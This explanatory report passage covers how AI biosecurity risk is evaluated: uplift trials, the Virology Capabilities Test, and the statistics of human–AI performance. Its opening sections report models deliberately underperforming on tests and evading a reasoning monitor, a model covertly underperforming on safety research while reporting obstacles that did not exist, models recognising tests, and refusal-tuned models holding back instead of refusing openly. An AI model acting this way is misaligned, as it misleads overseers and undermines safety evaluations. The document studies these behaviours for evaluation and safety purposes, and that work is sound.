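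Evaluators may also fail to notice sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game between two teams. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do worse on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other team had to identify those two. After up to 160 person-hours, it had classified only one of the five models correctly, having missed one sandbagger and accused all three harmless models. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it still classified only two correctly.

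Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. But an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need that proof, and Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term remedy.

Training on correct demonstrations would be harder to apply to an uplift trial. The game used tests with clear right answers, and training the models on a different test didn't work. An uplift trial may involve weeks of open-ended conversation, and it is hard to say what a correct demonstration of that would be. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model with a password may be easier to restore to full performance than one that has its own reason for holding back.

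Taylor and colleagues suggest that sandbagging could arise by accident if developers train a model to stop refusing but correct only its explicit refusals. The model might then learn to be unhelpful in less obvious ways. This is a particular concern for uplift trials, since many use versions of a model that no longer refuse.

More recent models are better at hiding that they are sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do badly on a multiple-choice test of potentially dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from about 85 to 69 per cent. The company also told them to evade a monitor, another AI model that reads the reasoning a model writes out before answering. The monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra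 if the model tried to sandbag covertly. When the instructions mentioned the monitor without asking Astra to evade it, Astra did not hide its reasoning on this test.

Two months later, OpenAI described a case in which nobody had told the model to underperform. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's researchers had noticed that during safety work Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as research on AI capabilities. Astra met about 10 per cent of the hidden marking criteria on the safety tasks and about 16 per cent on the others. In most of the sessions where the researchers first noticed the problem, Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors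 did not flag it.

Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He suggests a simpler explanation, that the model treats these tasks as sketchy and underperforms instead of openly refusing. If he is right, the finding is less alarming as a sign of hidden aims but may be more worrying for uplift trials, because few tasks look sketchier than ones that resemble steps towards a biological weapon. A trial could then find little uplift because the model held back without saying so, and neither the volunteers nor the researchers would have reason to suspect it.

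### Knowing that it is a test

A model that held back only during tests would first have to recognise that it was being tested. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from evaluations and the rest from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research also found this ability in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

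A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or act on it if it does, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as upper bounds. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, looked at how often Astra mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning without being asked. According to OpenAI, it did so in 41 per cent of samples at one setting and 51 per cent at the highest. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one Apollo test, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo considered Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about its alignment, because Astra recognised the tests so often and Apollo had only three days to run them.

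Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's results. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real situations. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57 to 84 per cent of test attempts, but all six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their results seem to have depended most on what they thought the test was measuring. They succeeded 61 per cent of the time when they guessed correctly, but only 23 per cent when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so the size of the gap between test and real use is uncertain.

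If a model detects that it is being tested, an uplift trial could underestimate or overestimate how much it helps people. The model might hold back if it treats an alarming question as a test of its caution, or try harder than it would for a real user if it treats the question as an exam. Trials with volunteers are probably harder to detect than lists of exam questions, because a confused novice who keeps coming back with new problems looks a lot like an ordinary user. The subject matter could still reveal that it is a trial.

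### What passing one test implies about the other

If an uplift trial finds no improvement and the model performed as well as it could, the model is probably of little use for that task to people like the volunteers. It might still be able to write software unaided for hours, and the trial provides no evidence about its aims.

If an autonomy test shows that a model can't manage a long project, that gives some reassurance about sabotage, because the model is also unlikely to manage a long project in secret. The result gives almost no reassurance about whether the model's advice could help someone do serious harm.

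A worrying result on an autonomy test is a good reason to expect uplift in the same field unless safeguards prevent it, because a model that can complete a whole project by itself can usually explain the project to someone else. A reassuring result is weaker evidence that the model won't provide uplift, since many good advisers couldn't do the job themselves.

Uplift trials now depend in one respect on the other kind of evidence. A trial that finds no uplift is reassuring only if researchers have reason to believe the model wasn't hiding its ability. In 2023 they could mostly assume this, because the models were too weak to hide much. With a model like Astra, they need evidence about its behaviour under observation before they can draw conclusions from the volunteers' results.

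### An ordinary route to a very large harm

Threat models based on uplift are sometimes called prosaic because they involve a human attacker and familiar kinds of attack, but the harm is not necessarily small. Someone who used AI help to start an engineered pandemic might, in principle, cause an existential catastrophe. Harm from an AI system acting alone can also be minor, such as the deletion of some files.

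Still, most of the harms that uplift evaluations cover would be far smaller than this. Shevlane and colleagues set the threshold for extreme risk at tens of thousands of deaths. There are more than eight billion people, so an attack could meet that threshold by killing about one person in 100,000. A collapse that left survivors would also be existential if they never recovered, but nobody knows how large a disaster would cause such a collapse. Evidence that a model helps people carry out a serious attack is therefore only a small part of the case that it adds to existential risk.

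The routes can also overlap. A thief who orders a stolen model to do damage might later want to stop it and find that nobody can. This would not be loss of control as defined here, because a user chose the aim, but people trying to stop the system would face much the same problem.

### Novices, experts and existential risk

After a large laboratory trial found that chatbots did not significantly increase the number of novices who completed a set of biology tasks, some critics argued in 2026 that such trials measure the wrong thing, because expert uplift matters more for existential risk. They also argued that experts benefit from a better model before novices do, because experts know what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one. If developers wait for novices to succeed, they may keep releasing models long after experts have started to benefit from them.

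The critics also pointed to past attackers. Aum Shinrikyo's members included people with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and the culprit in the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States was probably a senior biodefence researcher. On this view, the most worrying user has some training but is stuck on a specific problem of the sort a chatbot might solve.

The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million would kill millions of people given the chance, that makes 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. Defenders of the expert view answered that their argument was about timing, and that an expert's attempt would probably do more damage.

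The reply is stronger than it first appears, but it doesn't show that the trials are adequate. On those figures, a model that raised every willing expert's chance of success from zero to 100% would add only 0.2 successful attacks. The 300 novices would add as many if each one's chance rose by less than 0.07 percentage points. No trial of a realistic size could detect such a small change, so there is reason to worry about novices even when a trial finds no effect on them.

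All of this assumes that experts and novices are equally likely to want mass death, and there is no good evidence for that. The anthrax case suggests that the number of willing experts is not negligible, though one case is not enough to estimate a rate. People with skills between those of novices and experts may matter more. One participant in the debate expected the main uplift in 2027 and 2028 to go to people with a bachelor's degree in biology or chemistry who are good at using AI.

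The claim that expert uplift comes before novice uplift holds only if both groups are attempting the same task. OpenAI has one capability threshold for meaningfully helping novices create known severe threats, and a higher one that a model can reach by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. It treated Astra as having reached the first but not the second. This is consistent with the claim because the expert's task is much harder. Existential risk seems to depend more on new threats than on known ones, which humanity has survived so far. That is probably a better reason to study expert uplift than the claim that it comes first.

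Uplift to experts is difficult to study because experts vary so much. Someone three years past a doctorate and a professor with twenty years in the field may both qualify. One participant proposed having each expert do two matched tasks, one with a model and one with only the internet, so that each person's results can be compared with their own. Half would start with the model. Another participant thought random assignment would be enough if researchers could recruit about a hundred experts. The paired design needs fewer people, but those who use the model first may learn something that helps them in the task without it, which would make the uplift look smaller than it is.

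## Why a model's test score is not its user's score

Recruiting a hundred experts for a trial is slow and expensive, so evaluators often start by testing the model alone on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. A developer can run the same benchmark on every new version of a model and compare the scores. But a benchmark measures only the model's answers, not what a person does with them.

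### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is one of the most widely used benchmarks in biosecurity. Its 322 questions describe practical problems in virology experiments and ask what went wrong or what to do next, and 221 of them include an image. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists originally wrote more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience. After other experts reviewed the questions, SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer with a web search, along with a small amount of material it judged too hazardous.

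A model can know a lot and still score low, because the marking is strict. In the usual format, the model has to select the true statements from a list of four to ten. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a downloadable model, explains that an answer earns credit only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. Someone who judges each of six statements correctly 78 per cent of the time will get the question right only about 23 per cent of the time, if the mistakes are independent. At 90 per cent per statement, the score rises to 53 per cent.

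Those invented figures are close to the real scores. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions that SecureBio matched to the specialties they had named. OpenAI's o3, the leading model when SecureBio published the results in 2025, scored 43.8 per cent on the whole test and beat 94 per cent of the virologists on the questions matched to them. In April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52 per cent and did better than every expert who had taken the test (SecureBio, 2026). SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) puts the next flagship at about 54 per cent.

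Models that anyone can download do about as well. On the text-only questions of a revised 2026 edition, GLM-5.2 scored 56.4 per cent and Beam 52 per cent, while experts scored 21.1 per cent. The editions contain different questions, so small gaps between these figures and the earlier ones mean little.

The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, so the VCT measures agreement with an expert consensus. SecureBio suggests that models do well because they have learned from the scattered writings of many specialists, while each virologist has only their own knowledge. It also found a few questions on which the models' answers consistently differed from the key, and it isn't clear that the models were wrong.

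LAB-Bench covers more of biology. *K-Bench* (2026) describes it as a set of research tasks that test how well a model reasons about the literature, understands protocols, works with sequences and interprets figures. The successor to LAB-Bench requires written answers and sets the problems in more realistic contexts. *LABBench2* (2026) reports that accuracy was 26 to 46 per cent lower than on the original, depending on the model. Scores can therefore fall sharply when the questions are more like real work, even before a user is involved.

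### The inference that lapsed

Developers used to take some reassurance from low benchmark scores, which they could get without recruiting volunteers. If a model answered laboratory questions worse than specialists did, it would give its users worse advice than a specialist could, so it seemed unlikely to be of serious help towards a weapon.

A model's test score was always a rough guide to how much the model could help its users. A model that gets 15 per cent of virology questions right is a poor substitute for a virologist, but it might help a novice who would get 2 per cent. The score was still useful for screening because a model that did badly would often mislead its users, and because the help people feared most was the kind only an expert could give.

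SecureBio found that o3 beat 94 per cent of the virologists in their own specialties, so the developer of a comparable model could no longer rely on the premise that its model knew less than experts about this kind of problem. SecureBio also tested older models and found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, beat the median virologist. The premise had therefore been false for about a year, and anyone who relied on the inference for virology during that time was mistaken, though no test then existed that would have shown it.

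A model that beats experts doesn't necessarily give novices serious help. Virologists wrote the questions, so each one already contains the details that matter. A novice with a failed experiment has to notice what is odd, decide what is relevant and describe it to the model.

SecureBio acknowledges the objection that asking such detailed questions already takes expertise. It replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where only an expert could help. This is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't test it.

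The experts' own scores are another reason for caution. They average 22 per cent on the VCT but do virology for a living, so a high score can't be necessary for success in the laboratory. At work they can repeat an experiment, look at the result and ask a colleague, none of which the test allows. If their success depends on skills that the test leaves out, someone who lacks those skills may fail in the laboratory even with a score of 54 per cent.

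SecureBio also asked some of the virologists whether a model that matched their performance would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but none used such models in their work. Reflection AI cautions that the VCT doesn't directly assess how much a model improves a user's experimental performance.

High scores are now too common to help much in comparing models. Reflection AI ran 13 downloadable models on a related test about work with human pathogens. All of them scored between 48 and 61 per cent, above the expert reference score of 31 per cent. Beating the expert score is therefore no reason for a developer to protect one release more heavily than another.

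### From the model's answer to the person's success

A person who depends on a model for an answer has to ask the right question, the model has to answer it correctly, and the person has to recognise the answer as right and use it. The chance that all of this happens is

P(success with model) = P(good question) × P(correct answer) × P(person uses it)

where each probability assumes that the earlier parts went well. Suppose that a novice asks a good question 70 per cent of the time, the model answers good questions correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the novice recognises and uses a correct answer 60 per cent of the time:

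0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.38

A benchmark supplies a good question and marks the model's answer directly, so this model would score 0.9. The novice using it succeeds less than half as often. A perfect model would raise the novice's chance of success only to 0.42, whereas training the novice to use 90 per cent of correct answers would raise it to 0.57.

Uplift can be even smaller, because people also succeed without the model. If the same novice has a 0.3 chance of success with an ordinary web search, a model that is three times as accurate as the novice adds only 8 percentage points. With a baseline of 0.4, using the model would slightly lower the novice's chance of success.

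The formula assumes that the person tries once and has no other source of information. A person who realises the first attempt failed can ask again, and a second independent attempt would raise the chance from 0.38 to 0.61. In a laboratory, a dead culture makes the failure obvious, but a written exercise usually gives no sign of it, so the volunteer hands in the wrong answer.

The three probabilities also change from model to model. Follow-up questions from the model can make up for missing details in a poor question. Clear explanations may make a correct answer easier to recognise, but a very confident tone may also make a wrong answer harder to reject. When a benchmark score rises by ten points, the user's success rate could therefore rise by more than that, or fall.

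Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that uplift studies separate these effects by testing people alone, the model alone and people with the model on the same tasks. If people with the model beat the model alone, they are contributing something of their own. If they only match it, they may just be passing on its output. If they do worse, they are losing some of the model's ability, which a more skilled user might recover.

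This comparison makes sense only for tasks that a model can attempt by itself, which rules out physical work.

### A trial of medical advice

The clearest demonstration of the gap comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance or stay at home. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, any source they liked.

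The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. On both measures, these users did no better than the control group, so the models provided no uplift.

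Under the three-part split, if the models had been as accurate in conversation as they were alone, the participants' two parts, asking and using, would both have succeeded at most 36 per cent of the time (34.5 divided by 94.9), and less often if some participants worked out the condition for themselves. The gap was narrower for the course of action, but people can often guess whether an illness needs a doctor, so participants would probably have made some of those correct choices without the model.

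According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information back. The models had done well alone partly because they received the whole scenario at once, whereas a participant might leave out an important symptom. Simulated conversations did not predict the problem, so evaluators can't simply replace the volunteers with another AI model playing the patient.

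The study fairly tested how members of the public use a chatbot for a short, unfamiliar task, but it is weaker evidence about how an attacker would use one. The participants read about an imaginary illness and had little reason to persist. Someone planning a serious crime could spend months learning what to ask. The three models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting missing details from the user.

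### Other experiments on people working with AI

Most experiments find that AI helps people more than it did in the medical trial. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 measured effects from 106 experiments, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

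The measure was Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their typical spread, with a correction for small samples. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a lead of 0.64 means the average person with AI does better than about 74 per cent of people without it.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers, so the results might not have applied to chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. Its October 2026 update covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. It found the same pattern, with people using AI 0.53 ahead of people alone and 0.35 behind the better of the person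 or the AI alone.

The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the effects came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so neither average is a good prediction for any particular task. The researchers' manual check of the automated process, which they call a sanity check, covered only about 30 papers at each stage.

The 2024 analysis found that people and AI working together did best, compared with the better of the two working alone, when the person was more capable than the AI. When the AI was more capable, adding a person often made the result worse. The 2026 update found that people improved most over working alone when the AI was stronger than they were. These findings are compatible because a weak performer with a strong model has a lot to gain but may still fail to use much of what the model offers.

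A biology novice with a recent model is in that position. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that models alone often outperform the novices using them.

The shortfall may partly reflect how researchers run these experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined all 74 studies behind the 2024 analysis. Participants typically had one session with about 30 tasks, no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Without that feedback, they could hardly learn when to trust the AI.

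Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions that gave people this feedback. The combinations were 0.12 ahead of the better partner in those conditions and 0.17 behind without feedback. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and the evidence of a difference between them was only tentative.

The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. People were about 0.3 ahead of the better partner with feedback and about 0.3 behind without it. An explanation seems to help mainly when people can find out whether it led them to the right answer. But none of the studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so some other difference between the experiments could be responsible.

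If Berger and colleagues are right, the gap between the model's score and the user's should close fastest where mistakes show up quickly. A programmer can run code and see within seconds whether the model's advice worked, while a person growing cells may wait days for a result and then not know which step caused it. Volunteers who write a plan on paper get no such feedback, so such a trial may understate what they could learn to do with a model over several months.

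### Trusting the model too much or too little

Users over-rely on a model when they accept its wrong answers, and under-rely on it when they ignore its right answers or don't ask at all. Both make a person less likely to benefit from the model, but they can distort a trial in different directions.

Novices tend to rely on a model too much because they lack the knowledge to check its answers. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed veterans of Cold War bioweapons programmes, points out in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that users who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. Models can mislead experts too. The same article reports that when experts proposed an unworkable idea to Anthropic's models, the models often elaborated on it encouragingly instead of suggesting something else. People can therefore use a model heavily without using it well.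 In the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the participants who used models more did not perform better.

In an invented example, three volunteers each answer questions correctly 30 per cent of the time without a model. With a model, each volunteer either accepts its answer or falls back on their own. The trusting volunteer accepts every answer. The sceptical volunteer accepts three answers in ten, regardless of whether they are right. The discerning volunteer has learned where the model goes wrong, and accepts 95 per cent of its correct answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones.

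| Chance of a correct final answer | Model right 90% of the time | Model right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 30% | 30% |
| Trusting volunteer | 90% | 20% |
| Sceptical volunteer | 48% | 27% |
| Discerning user | 89% | 36% |

When the model is usually wrong, over-reliance makes a trial's estimate of uplift too low. Volunteers who trust the model do worse than people without it, so a developer might conclude that it is harmless, although a discerning user would gain 6 points from it.

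When the model is usually right, trusting volunteers do slightly better than the discerning user, who rejects some correct answers. Written tasks can exaggerate this advantage, because a volunteer can get full marks for a plan copied from the model without understanding it, but anyone who wanted to carry out the plan would need to understand it. A trial in which many volunteers copy could therefore overstate what even a determined user would achieve in practice.

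Under-reliance usually makes the estimate too low. With the better model, sceptical volunteers gain only 18 points, while a discerning user gains 59. This is the main worry about trials that give novices an unfamiliar chatbot and little training, because a determined attacker has a strong incentive to learn to use it well.

Under-reliance can also make the estimate too high, because practice doesn't always improve judgement. Someone who uses a model every day for emails and homework, and finds it nearly always right, may stop questioning it. In a field where the model is usually wrong, this practised user would behave like the trusting volunteer and succeed 20 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the sceptical volunteers in a trial. Persistence doesn't help if the person keeps following advice without finding out that it is bad.

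Averages hide some of this variation. Suppose one volunteer in twenty is a discerning user of the better model and the rest are sceptical. The group's average would be 50 per cent, only 2 points higher than if everyone were sceptical, but the discerning users would succeed 89 per cent of the time. Research on ordinary uses of AI mostly concerns the average user, but Vaccaro and colleagues argue in their framework for uplift studies that misuse research should focus on the worst that determined users could do.

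They recommend that researchers decide in advance which conditions are most likely to increase the danger and, where possible, vary them within the study. These conditions include training people to use the model, better tools, more computing time for each answer and repeated sessions in which people can learn. If trained volunteers do much better than untrained ones with the same model, the untrained group's result is a poor guide to what a practised attacker could do.

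Training can't reproduce everything about an attacker's situation. Volunteers have nothing to hide, so they can describe their problem to the model in full. A real attacker might fear that the developer keeps records and leave out details needed for a correct answer.

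## Trials on written and computer tasks

A written test is the cheapest way to find out how much a model helps its users. The two groups, one with a model and one with only the internet, get the same assignment, such as drafting a plan, writing a laboratory protocol or answering difficult questions. Experts then mark the work. They may judge each plan as a whole by how likely it seems to succeed, or follow a rubric that lists the points a good answer should contain and the marks for each.

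The researchers also have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. A trial with safeguards on measures what an ordinary customer could get from the product, while a trial without them is closer to what someone could do with a stolen copy or after finding a way past the safeguards. Developers call a version without safeguards "helpful-only", but it may still refuse some tasks or underperform on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a safety report published with the model, reports that this occasionally happened on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks. Anthropic doesn't think this significantly affected its conclusions.

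### The first trials, in 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports one of the first trials with a control group, run by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. About a dozen small teams played non-state attackers planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a chatbot. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Experts rated the viability of each plan and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

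The teams worked far more hours than the volunteers in most later trials, which makes the exercise fairly realistic. But each team worked on a single plan, so the comparison depended on about a dozen scores and could have missed even a sizeable benefit from the chatbots.

OpenAI's own study, published soon afterwards, produced the scores used in Walsh's risk calculation. It had 100 participants, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. In each group, 25 people had GPT-4 and 25 did not. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of ten for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

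Critics soon disputed how OpenAI had tested for significance. The company had compared the groups on several measures besides accuracy, including the completeness of the answers and the time taken. Each extra comparison makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by luck, so OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, for example, a difference counts as significant only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 0.5 per cent of the time, instead of 5 per cent. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that this was too strict, and that other reasonable analyses of the same data would have found a significant gain.

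In a trial of this size, the choice of statistical test greatly affects the chance of detecting a real effect. If a chatbot raises scores by half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread), a trial with 25 people in each group would detect this about 40 per cent of the time at the usual threshold, but only about 13 per cent at the stricter one. Combining the experts and students into groups of 50, and testing a single outcome at the usual threshold, would raise the chance to about 70 per cent.

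A strict correction makes sense when the main worry is a false alarm, but in a safety test, missing a real danger is usually worse, so Marcus had a good point. Choosing the more sensitive test after seeing the data, however, makes a false alarm more likely. Researchers can avoid this by naming one main outcome before the trial starts. Whichever test is right, OpenAI's result is weak evidence that GPT-4 was no help, because the study could easily have missed a moderate gain.

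Both results are now mainly of historical interest because they concern GPT-4 and other models of its generation. Later trials of models from 2025 and 2026 also used an internet-only control group and mostly found clearer gains.

### Anthropic's trials

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared seven AI developers in 2025 and listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

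Participants with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, scored about two and a half times as high as the control group. Zhang and colleagues call the uplift in Anthropic's trials notable and say it contributed to the company's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter protections.

A trial with nine people in each group can reliably detect only very large effects. The true difference must be at least about 1.4 standard deviations for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A difference that large would put the average person with the model ahead of about 92 per cent of people without it. Anthropic's result is fairly good evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, but with so few people, the size of the gain is very uncertain. A trial of this size that found no difference would give little reassurance.

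In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a harder trial for people with doctoral-level training in biology but no background in biological weapons or defence. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a virus that is difficult to make but already described in the scientific literature. The rubric had 96 points and listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

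| Who wrote the protocols | Number of people or runs | Average critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The internet-only control group had six people, and the earlier trial of Opus 4.5 had its own control group of 11. Anthropic reports that the biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the control group. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and all but two participants had at least four critical failures. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, as did the best one written with Opus 4.6.

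Critical failures are more informative than total marks, because a protocol can earn 90 of the 96 points and still be useless. A rough calculation shows how far these protocols were from working. An average of 4.3 failures out of 18 means that a protocol failed on about 24 per cent of the critical points. If the failures were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them would be

0.76¹⁸ ≈ 0.007

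or less than 1 per cent. The same calculation for Opus 4.6 gives about 0.03 per cent. An apparently modest improvement in the average therefore makes a flawless protocol more than 25 times as likely, while leaving it very unlikely. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 failures notable, which corresponds to a chance of about 15 per cent. Failures probably cluster in the weaker protocols, so all these figures may be too low.

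The results for the two Opus models show why small differences should be given little weight. Opus 4.6 is the newer model, but the biologists who used it had more critical failures than those who used Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days and the Opus 4.6 group over only three, which may have mattered. With ten people in each group, chance is also a plausible explanation.

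Mythos Preview wrote five protocols alone, and they scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the protocols written by the biologists who used it. On this task, the average biologist seems to have added little to what the model could write without help.

In Anthropic's other April trial, ten biologists with similar training had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe, and several outside experts graded each plan. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if even one plan had been credible, clearly benefited from the model and stood out from the results with earlier models. No plan met this standard, and the graders found technical gaps in even the best ones.

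Anthropic describes no control group for this second trial, so the graders had to judge the model's contribution from the finished plans alone. The trial provides some evidence of what people could achieve with Mythos Preview, but it doesn't measure uplift.

Specialists got further with the same model. Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to use it to try to develop a catastrophic weapon on paper, and most reached a plan that they thought had only narrow gaps. The median expert rated the model's help at 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Anthropic concluded that the model mainly multiplies the abilities people already have. Several of the experts thought it helped most in the areas they knew least about, but one pointed out that they would also be least likely to notice its mistakes there.

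### Human tests without a control group

The September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 reports no comparison with an internet-only group. Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier of AI capabilities, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. Its tests of Mythos 5.1 with people were mainly expert ratings and an exercise in planning a defence against an engineered crop disease.

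In the exercise, five biologists with doctoral-level training each worked with an expert on language models. Two teams included a specialist in plant diseases, and the other three had generalists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that the model largely closed the gap in expertise.

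A defensive task has the advantage that the developer can describe it openly. But this exercise doesn't show how large the gap would have been without the model, because no team worked without it. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model, and they may be right, but this is only their own estimate.

*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic's overall conclusion about the model but criticises its reliance on subjective judgements from so few people. In chemistry, for example, two of Anthropic's three experts considered the model's help comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a score of zero. More experts would at least have shown whether the third opinion was unusual.

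### Fifty-seven novices and eight sets of tasks

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at SecureBio or the AI data company Scale AI, tested two groups of novices on a much wider range of tasks. The first group was ten people, mostly with backgrounds outside science such as English, film and psychology. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. The second group was 47 people who had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program. Each of them usually did a single computer task, either with models or without.

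All participants counted as novices because they had little or no experience with complex biological experiments. That definition allowed some variation in experience, and one participant in the control condition wrote that they had drawn on past laboratory work.

The eight sets of tasks included the Virology Capabilities Test, other tests of laboratory knowledge and two sets of longer computer tasks. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for a virology design exercise. People in the model condition could consult several commercial models and compare their answers. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4, all with their ordinary safeguards on. People in the control condition had to avoid even the AI-written summaries in search results.

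After statistical adjustment, access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The odds ratio was 4.16, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Zhang and colleagues describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate, but an odds ratio compares odds, not accuracy. The odds of a correct answer are

odds = p / (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the answer is correct. At an accuracy of 5 per cent, the odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying this by 4.16 gives 0.219, which converts back to an accuracy of about 18 per cent. The novices were therefore about three and a half times as accurate with the models, and the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy of between 12 and 27 per cent.

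An odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two groups' accuracies when correct answers are rare, but very different when they are common. If the control group had got half its answers right, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean the other group got about 81 per cent right, only 1.6 times as many. Treating 4.16 as a multiple of accuracy would give an impossible 208 per cent.

*Novice Uplift?*, a newsletter post drafted with the help of a chatbot, objects that the headline ratio hides how poorly the novices still did. Their accuracy of 17 per cent is low, but experts also do badly on the more strictly marked tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, expert virologists scored 22.2 per cent, while novices scored 5.1 per cent without models and 27.7 per cent with them.

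### Comparing the novices with experts and with the models

The novices with models beat the experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. These three included the virology test and a test on work with human pathogens, where the novices scored 41.3 per cent and the experts 31 per cent. The experts did better on a test of molecular biology methods, scoring 32.5 per cent to the novices' 25.3 per cent.

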